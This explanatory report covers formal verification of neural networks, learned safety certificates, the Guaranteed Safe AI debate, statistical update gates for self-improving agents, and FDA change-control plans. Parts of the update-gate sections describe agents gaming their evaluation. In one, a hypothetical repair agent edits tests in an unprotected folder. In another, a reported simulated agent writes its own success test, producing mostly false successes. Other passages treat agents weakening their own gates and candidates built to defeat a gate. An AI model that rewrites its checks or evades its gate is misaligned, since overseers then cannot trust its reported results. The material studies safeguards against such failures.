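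for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

where Φ is the network, X is the region of inputs and S is the set of unacceptable outputs. For an image classifier, X might contain every version of a photo in which each colour value moves by at most 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. S would then contain every output that names the wrong object. A small photo has 3,072 colour values, so X contains more than 10^2,000 images, and a test could sample only a tiny fraction of them.

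### Bounding what a network can output

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to cover a whole region at once. It carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. Consider a tiny network with one input x and two neurons. Each neuron computes ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is therefore always 0. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, interval bounds give:

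| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| First neuron | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Second neuron | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Output | 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 | 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 |

These limits are sound, meaning that the true output never falls outside them. They are also loose, because the calculation treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. If the output must stay within 0.05 of zero, the verifier has to return "unknown", even though the network easily meets the requirement. A verifier that can fail in this way is called incomplete.

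Branch-and-bound splits the region and recomputes the limits on each piece. With two halves, each 0.1 wide, the limits are −0.1 and 0.1. With four quarters they are −0.05 and 0.05, which proves the requirement. Meanwhile, the verifier searches for an input that breaks the requirement, and stops if it finds one. Cutting each input's range into four produces only four pieces for one input but about a million for ten, and an image has thousands of inputs.

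Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Many verifiers use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as the points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by an amount between −1 and 1. In this example, x = 1 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1. Both neurons also equal 1 + 0.1e, so their difference is exactly 0.

This works because x stays positive. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU has a kink inside the range, and the verifier must approximate it with a straight line plus an error term. Each neuron gets its own error term, so the output limits become −0.05 and 0.05. The verifier can remove this error by splitting the range at the kink. Both neurons are 0 on the negative side and equal x on the positive side, so their difference is exactly 0 on both sides. Large networks can have many neurons with a kink in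 range, and 30 such neurons allow up to about a billion combinations of sides to check. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by penalising the worst output that the bounds allow. In the tiny network, suppose the output is a times the first neuron minus b times the second. For positive a and b, the interval limits are 0.2(a + b) apart, so training pushes both weights towards zero. With a = b = 0, the network computes the same function as before, and plain intervals are enough to prove that its output is always 0.

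This pressure shrinks some weights that real networks need, which lowers their accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for networks trained with a recent method of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten types of object. "Certified" is the share of photos for which a verifier proved that no permitted change alters a correct answer.

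| Permitted change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2 steps the wide network looks less robust, but it also has more undecided cases. If all of those were robust, its figure would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. The verifier's limits therefore make it impossible to say which network is more robust.

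### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which organisers run competing verifiers on the same questions, using cloud machines of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition compared 13 tools, most of them running on a single graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the input. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied widely between sets of questions:

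| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time per question | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Up to 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
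| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The winner answered every question about the largest network, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. It did not answer more than a third of the questions about the tiny transformers, which the organisers of that set had deliberately made hard by removing the ones a basic method could prove. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which round many internal values to +1 or −1, because such a jump is hard to enclose between straight lines.

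The verifier is part of the trusted base, because a bug in it can produce a false proof. NeuralSAT finished fourth although the organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect. On 60 questions designed to catch unsound tools, some with well-hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers. The winner's 123 is the safer figure, because that set contains few or no known counterexamples and would hardly expose an unsound tool, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Rounding can also cause errors, since many verifiers reason about exact numbers while real networks run on rounded ones. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with each positive answer.

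None of these networks is a large language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts. A verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs whose structure a formula or grammar can describe.

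The sentence classifiers in the contest avoid the problem because their designers verify only a small part of the system. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the result, for example as a request for medical advice. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their numerical versions, and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The repair company could check its detector of secrets in the same way. The proof would not cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, or the language model's conversion of sentences into numbers.

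Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting the algorithm a network has learned as code and proving properties of the code instead. In his example, an automated method studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote its algorithm in Python. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Because the proof covers only the code, the operator would have to run the code in place of the network or show separately that the two agree.

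A proof, like an acceptance test, covers only one version of the model. No general procedure can determine whether a given property holds for arbitrary programs that rewrite themselves.

### Certificates for controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, so a proof about one output is little help in predicting where the system will be after a thousand steps. Control engineers instead use a certificate, a function of the state with properties that are easy to check one step at a time but imply something about the whole run.

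A Lyapunov function certifies that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step, much as a ball in a bowl loses energy until it rests at the bottom. A barrier function certifies that a system never enters an unsafe state. Call it h, and let h be negative at every unsafe state and at least zero at every starting state. If the policy π chooses the actions and f gives the next state, the condition in discrete time is

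h(f(x, π(x))) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so a system that starts with h at or above zero stays there forever. A smaller α forces the system to approach the boundary more slowly.

Suppose a robot x metres from a wall can move any distance u towards it, but must stay at least 1 metre away. Let h(x) = x − 1 and α = 0.5. The condition becomes x − u − 1 ≥ 0.5(x − 1), which simplifies to u ≤ 0.5(x − 1). From 5 metres the robot may advance 2 metres, from 3 metres it may advance 1, and it never comes closer than 1 metre.

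The same inequality can filter actions. If a learned policy proposes to advance 3 metres from a distance of 5, the filter reduces the move to 2. Safety then depends on the barrier function, the model f and the filter, not on the policy's reliability. Every state with h ≥ 0 must also have at least one action that satisfies the inequality. This condition fails for a robot with momentum if h depends only on distance, since a fast robot at 5 metres may be unable to brake in time. The barrier must then account for speed, and for systems with many variables, few engineers could write one by hand.

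Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the certificate, often together with the controller. A common procedure is a loop:

1. A learner trains the controller and the certificate on sample states, with a penalty wherever the condition fails.
2. A checker searches the whole region of states for one that breaks the condition. It can do this with a neural network verifier, by treating the controller, the model f and the certificate as one large network.
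3. If the checker finds such a state, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. If the checker proves that there is none, the loop ends.

The loop may never end, for example because no valid certificate exists for the task. If it ends, the result is a proof, regardless of how well the training went.

VNN-COMP 2026 included two sets of questions about learned certificates. One set concerned a Lyapunov function and a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. Each of the 80 questions covered a different ring-shaped region of states, and the average time limit was about 27 seconds. Two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12, and no other tool proved any. The other set contained 12 safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, and the best tools proved six and refuted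 six. These systems are small. The quadrotor proofs are about a neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so they hold for a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

Random disturbances such as wind require a weaker guarantee, one that holds with a certain probability. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use a certificate V that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least λ in unsafe states. Until the system reaches its target or V exceeds λ, V must fall by some fixed amount per step on average. Because the average starts at no more than 1 and only falls, at most one run in 20 can ever reach V = 20, so with λ = 20 the system reaches its target safely at least 95% of the time. They also prove a tighter bound, which matters for long tasks because a robot that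 crosses five rooms, with a 95% guarantee for each, has only a 77% guarantee for the whole route.

The guarantee has no time limit, whereas testing covers only finite runs and so can't confirm that a robot would never arrive. But the method requires knowing how the system moves and how the disturbances are distributed.

### Proofs for general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. It calls for a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can produce a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

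Nora Ammann defends the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Developers now rely mainly on finding and fixing examples of bad behaviour, but they cannot test every input or every future environment. Ammann argues that powerful AI should have to meet the kind of standard already applied to aircraft and nuclear power plants, with the burden of proof on the developer.

The proposal does not require verifying the internals of a large neural network. Steve Omohundro, one of its co-authors, concedes in a comment on Ammann's post that bounding methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, and he instead wants a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI may run any computation, but it must supply a proof that its solution meets the specification. Checking a proof is simple even when finding it was hard, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only after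 doing this check.

Critics doubt the world model and the specification more than the verifier. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive such proofs, and that even with those rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares asking for a model of biological harm to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

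Ammann replies that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, engineers can use it in a proof without knowing the exact temperature. Omohundro answers the biological objection by choosing an easier specification. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, so the proof would not need a theory of which sequences are harmful.

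The reply is right that a proof can rest on an incomplete model, but a sound model can also be too loose to be useful, like the interval bounds on the tiny network. A sound upper bound of 50 degrees proves that a machine with a limit of 60 will not overheat, but doesn't settle whether a machine with a limit of 40 will. One critic, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind can be tight enough to matter, but accepts that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains. Ammann's own examples are aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. The disagreement is therefore about open-ended settings such as conversation, where nobody has demonstrated the approach. An approved list shifts the difficulty to the board, which must still judge each sequence, and useful new sequences have to wait for its approval.

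The critic adds that Ammann's plan to watch for anomalies at runtime would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when observations contradict the model.

### When proofs become cheap

The main programme based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In an interview, ARIA (2025) described a shift to a wider toolkit for mathematical assurance of software and hardware as well as physical systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine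 learning to tools for writing and checking proofs, and chose cybersecurity as its first application.

In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, attackers repeatedly failed to break systems built on components such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system core. One of those systems was a crewed helicopter. The obstacle to verification was the work of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the system. AI agents can now do much of that work, and nobody has to trust them because a small, separate program checks each step of a proof. Certificates such as Lyapunov and barrier functions are likewise hard to find but much easier to check.

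The verification contest is one measure of how quickly AI can build such tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. This record is good evidence that the tool is sound, but the evidence comes from testing, not from a proof.

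Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proving scales up, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and overlooked cases in them. For the repair company, an AI agent might write a proof that the gate refuses every write to a folder on the protected list. If an engineer left a test folder off the list, the repair agent could edit the tests in it and the theorem would still be true. The ban on sending secrets is harder to prove, because the company would first have to define a secret precisely enough for a proof checker, and a password can look like any other string of characters.

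## Deciding which self-made changes an agent may keep

The repair company retrains its model every few weeks, so engineers can examine each new version. Other agents change themselves hundreds of times in one run by rewriting their prompts, adding skills, editing the code around the language model or training new weights. An update gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. If it rejects a change, the agent keeps running its current version.

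Suppose the repair agent proposes adding the line "read the failing test before editing any code" to its prompt. The update gate could run the agent with and without the line on the same bugs and compare the results. A single held-out test can settle whether to keep one change, but the gate has to decide on a long series of proposals, and each proposal may depend on the gate's earlier decisions.

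### Keeping whatever scores higher

Most self-improving agents keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever looks significant. Scores on a small set fluctuate, so some useless changes score higher by luck.

The experiments used language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly on school mathematics, and let each agent edit its own prompt. The acceptance rule used 40 problems to judge edits, and another 120 held-out problems were used to check whether each accepted edit had helped. In one setting, the prompt began with a harmful instruction, so the agent could make one real improvement by removing it. The usual rule accepted about three edits per run. Between 30% and 42% of them did not improve accuracy on the held-out problems, including 10% to 33% that lowered it.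 In another setting, no real improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The rule then accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

ZayxShawn's alternative is a betting test. The gate runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. On the rest, a candidate that is no better than the current version wins at most half the time. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half its wealth on the candidate each time, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. It accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Eight straight wins are enough for acceptance, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but a candidate that loses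 once needs ten wins.

This test is anytime-valid, which means its error limit holds however often the gate checks the results and whenever it stops. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops when the results look favourable. In the first setting, the betting gate accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. When the real improvement was smaller, the gate's caution led to a smaller gain of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 under the usual rule.

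An average gain can also hide new failures. An edit that fixes ten bugs and introduces nine others raises the score, but the company may not want it. The gate in *SAGE* (2026), which judges edits to an agent's skills, therefore counts a newly broken task more heavily than a newly fixed one.

### An error budget for the whole run

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so errors accumulate over a run. If 100 harmless-looking but useless edits each have an independent 5% chance of wrongful acceptance, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. ZayxShawn acknowledges this but found that a single correction for the whole run was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Keeping the per-candidate limit is reasonable when the errors are useless lines in a prompt, which do little damage, but it is less suitable for a company if a single bad edit could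 teach the agent to alter tests.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the error over the whole run. The title refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The operator chooses a total error rate δ, and one version of the method gives the k-th test the allowance

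δₖ = δ × 6 / (π²k²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the allowances add up to δ. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances of each error. The chance that the gate ever accepts a non-improving change is therefore at most δ, however many changes the agent proposes and whether or not the errors are independent.

With δ = 5%, the betting test becomes stricter as follows:

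| Test | Allowance | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 33 | 9 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 132 | 13 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 3,290 | 20 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 329,000 | 32 |

The allowance shrinks 10,000-fold by the hundredth test, but the number of straight wins needed rises less than fourfold. Detecting small improvements requires a larger increase in testing. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of samples. An edit that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points needs about 2,000 fresh tasks for an 80% chance of acceptance on the first test, and about 4,700 on the hundredth. An edit that raises it by 1 point needs a hundred times as many.

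The guarantee also requires the gate to freeze the candidate before it draws the test tasks, and to deduct the allowance before it reads any results. Failed and interrupted tests count too. An agent that could reset the counter would get the generous first allowance every time, so the counter, the test data and the evaluator belong to the trusted base and must be out of the agent's reach.

In one of the paper's experiments, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical integration routine. When changes had to pass only a quick screen on eight tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one accepted change that made no improvement, even though each run had only 40 rounds.

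### The anytime-valid gate of July 2026

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this method. The language model stays fixed, but the agent may edit its instructions, step limits and other parts of the surrounding software. For each proposed edit, the gate follows four steps:

1. It runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds.
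2. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the average gain, which remains valid under repeated checking. The confidence level depends on the edit's share of the error budget.
3. It subtracts a charge for how much the edit shifts the distribution of rewards.
4. It accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance, and otherwise keeps the current version.

The k-th test receives an allowance of δ / (3.39 k ln²(k + 1)). These allowances also add up to δ but eventually shrink more slowly, so the thousandth test gets about ten times as much as under the earlier formula.

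The tolerance in the last step can let through edits that make the agent slightly worse. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 accepted edits could together lower the agent's score by up to 20 points, even if every test worked correctly. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep.

The third step subtracts a penalty because an edit can change the mix of situations the agent will meet. The penalty is a sensitivity setting ε multiplied by a measure of the distance between the two versions' rewards. That distance is never smaller than the difference in average reward, so if ε were 1 or more, no edit could have a positive result.

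Sengupta proves no new theorem. Each statistical component has a published guarantee, but it is an open question whether the combination still limits errors over the whole run, because the agent chooses its proposals in response to the gate and accepted edits change the data the gate relies on. Wu and colleagues' theorem allows for the first problem if each test uses valid new evidence, but it assumes a fixed objective and a fixed distribution of tasks. Sengupta's correction for the second problem requires a known limit on ε, which nobody can estimate with a guarantee while the agent is running.

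The practical evidence is also thin. Sengupta tested the gate with GPT-5.5 on 52 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and the gate accepted no edits. The agent still solved 36 bugs, while a control with the same configuration solved 29. Since the gate had changed nothing, this seven-bug difference must come from random variation. The paper's main result on this model, a gain of five bugs from its full set of methods, is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. The full set excluded this gate because one round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the other scheduled methods combined.

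### Limiting what the agent can become

A self-improving agent can also fail by becoming flexible enough to fit any data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) illustrate this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* with a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The learner may change its training method, which only changes how it searches the same set of classification rules, or raise the polynomial's degree, which adds new rules to the set.

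A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 different points. Suppose a learner has 20 training examples and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit. By degree 19 it can fit all 20 perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. In that case, about half of its predictions on new examples would still be wrong.

The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for these polynomials. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all rules that the agent could reach by following its own procedure for changing itself. They prove that this family is PAC-learnable, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If it is finite, a large enough sample gives accurate error estimates for all the rules at once, but if it is infinite,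 no sample size is enough for every distribution.

The theorem concerns the whole family of rules the agent can reach, so limiting each step separately is not enough. An agent that holds only one rule at a time has a VC dimension of zero at each step, but it might still be able to reach every possible rule through a long series of edits.

Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

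- **Validation margin:** the error on a validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity cap:** the new rules stay inside a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the fixed family. Each version's measured error can be off by up to ε, so a measured fall of 2ε + τ means a true fall of at least τ. Ignoring a constant factor, ε is about √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n) for n validation examples. If the operator caps the degree at 9, then K = 10, and with 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, ε is about 3.6 percentage points. For τ = 1 point, the measured error must fall by 8.2 points.

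This large margin lets the agent reuse the same validation set for any number of edits without weakening the guarantee. The error budget had to shrink because each test added a new risk of error, whereas ε covers every rule in the fixed family from the start. τ also limits the number of accepted edits. If the error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the gate can accept at most 20 edits when τ is 1 percentage point.

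The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- Training and validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the loss has a fixed range.
- The operator fixes the family, the cap and the margins before looking at the validation data.
- The learner finds the best-fitting rule in each family it uses.
- If the agent can change several parts of itself, the cap covers all the combinations it could reach.
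- The gate stays fixed, or any change to it preserves the same cap.

The last assumption matters because an agent that seeks higher scores may get them by weakening its gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside or guarding it with another gate, but do not claim to have solved the resulting regress.

The theorem does not imply that very flexible models fail. Large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But the margin is impractical at that scale, because with K at one million, reducing ε to one percentage point would take about ten billion validation examples. For an agent built on a language model, the Two-Gate rule is more useful as a warning about unlimited growth than as a test an engineer could run.

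### The candidate that defeats its gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves a limit on how far a better gate can avoid these compromises. If the candidates may be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can be both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting every real improvement).

To see why, suppose that such a gate exists and that the current repair agent never fixes anything. Someone writes a new version that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on itself at startup. If the verdict is "accept", the new version does nothing useful, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the verdict is "refuse", the new version repairs bugs properly, so the gate has refused an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

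Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which the gate does not have to judge every candidate but only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one. The gate fails at this too, because they can construct a list whose first candidate works well only if the gate does not choose it, while all the others are no better than the current agent.

No gate that always reaches a verdict can be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, even if it uses coin tosses that the candidate cannot predict. For any one candidate, such a gate would have only finitely many possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary program could run through them all and return the more probable verdict, which would always be right. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

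Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and an agent can learn to predict the gate's verdicts from past ones. A gate that remembers earlier cases is also vulnerable, because each state of its memory has some candidate that defeats it. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a computer program guaranteed to return a verdict.

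These results describe the worst case. A gate may still judge an ordinary prompt edit correctly, and useful gates may still be possible for restricted kinds of change.

### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by restricting the gate to a finite list of candidates and giving credit only for correct answers produced within T steps. The gate can then run each candidate for T steps and return the first one that beats the current version. This procedure is sound, and it finds an improvement in the time-limited score whenever the list contains one. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores zero.

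The guarantee covers only the measured score, however. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the number of tasks the agent can eventually solve. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
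| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and abandons another. The gate measures only the first change, because the abandoned task never earned any credit. An error budget would not help, because there is no statistical error. Every update really does improve the measured score, without any deception by the candidates. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss.

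### Why refusing good changes can be acceptable

The impossibility theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, but a gate can still be one or the other. For example, a gate can be sound by accepting a change only with a proof of improvement that a reliable program can check, as the Gödel machine requires. Such a gate never accepts a change that fails to improve the stated score, but it misses infinitely many real improvements because no fixed system can prove them all.

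For many operators, wrongly refusing a good change is better than wrongly accepting a bad one. After a wrongful refusal, the operator still has the current agent, which can propose the change again with more evidence. Accepting a bad change alters the agent that will propose the next one, and restoring the old version may not undo what the agent did in the meantime. This reasoning assumes that the current agent is an acceptable fallback.

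### What gating costs and gains

In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) measured how much learning a strict gate can prevent. Several gates judged the same stream of policy updates for a simulated robot that pushed an object in a single step. A gate that used a range-based confidence bound admitted none. A gate that compared successes and failures on matched episodes admitted 31.6% with 2,000 episodes per stage. In separate runs, where each decision affected later learning and training replayed old experience, the robot learned best when it adopted every update.

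The range-based gate failed because it could not confirm that the robot had kept its old skills. Range-based bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, use only the range of possible results. With 2,000 episodes and 95% confidence, such a bound leaves a margin of about 5.5 percentage points, even if the robot behaves exactly as before. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 60,000 episodes. A paired test can give a smaller margin when the old and new versions rarely disagree. If they agree on all 2,000 episodes, a loss of more than about 0.15 points is unlikely.

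Other robot experiments favoured keeping only changes that had been shown to help. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revised the software around a robot's controller. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. When the agent kept only revisions that beat the current version, success on unseen simulated tasks rose from 51% to 67%. In another simulation, a robot that adopted newly trained policies only after a verified improvement reached 73.8% success, compared with 65.8% for training on a fixed schedule.

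These results are compatible if the proposed updates differ in quality. Suppose each good update adds one point, each bad one subtracts one, and a gate accepts a third of the good updates and none of the bad. If nine of ten updates are good, adopting them all gains 8 points and using the gate gains 3. If only five are good, adopting them all gains nothing and using the gate gains about 1.7. In Ma and Wu's task, replaying old experience may already have prevented most bad updates, and a bad update could not break anything. Nobody has yet compared the safety of the approaches on a physical robot.

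A gate can also do harm if its judge is wrong. Luo and colleagues report a simulated agent that wrote and saved its own test for success. Of the 699 later attempts that the test counted as successful, 91% had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the test reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The survey therefore recommends judging success with something that the update cannot rewrite.

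Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, makes this protection one of five conditions for accepting a change:

- The change brings a strict, verified gain and passes an adversarial test.
- The agent cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- The operator can reverse the change in one step.
- The evaluation includes fresh tests.
- The score measures externally verified correctness, and the model's stated confidence does not count.

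A program checked these conditions on all 72 inputs to a small model of the gate, and also caught five deliberately broken versions. In a run on real hardware, a small language model proposed a new strategy for its tasks. The gate accepted it, and accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the language model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. It also rejected every candidate on tasks that a capable model could already solve.

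The run shows that a strict gate can accept a large improvement. It is weaker evidence of what the gate added, because Soni reports only one run, graded by the project's own tests, and no comparison run without the gate. The 50-point gain came from the proposed strategy, and a simple rule that kept any candidate with higher verified accuracy would have made the same three decisions.

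## Learned changes that regulators approve in advance

An update gate can show that a change improves a score, but not that the change is authorized. For medical devices, aircraft and some other products, the authority to permit changes rests partly with a regulator. Rules written for fixed products require a manufacturer to seek permission again before each significant change, which is slow for a model that needs frequent retraining. A regulator can instead approve a set of future changes when it approves the product.

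### The US plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a set a predetermined change control plan. It proposed the idea for AI devices in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without applying again.

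According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach. It also states how often updates will occur, whether every device will receive the same ones, and whether they will be implemented automatically or manually. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, since changes that are harmless alone might interact badly. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps this structure.

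### From retraining to release

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction, and the software's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

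The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose that the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. An update then goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer collects new patient data as the protocol prescribes. It keeps the test data away from the developers and generally takes them from different hospitals than the training data.
2. It retrains the model by the method in the protocol.
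3. It compares the new model with the original device and with the latest version. False alarms must fall significantly, and the results must show with statistical confidence that sensitivity is at least 88%.
4. If the model fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. If the model passes, the manufacturer updates the label, informs users, releases the new version and monitors how it performs.

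The FDA does not examine the new model before its release. The manufacturer keeps the evidence in its own records, and the FDA does not intend to review the change again if the manufacturer followed the plan.

The comparison with the original device prevents bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many updates. If each update lowered sensitivity by 1.5 points, it would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the second update, at 87%, would fail against the original. Similarly, manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on sale must compare it with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. They can use a later version only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

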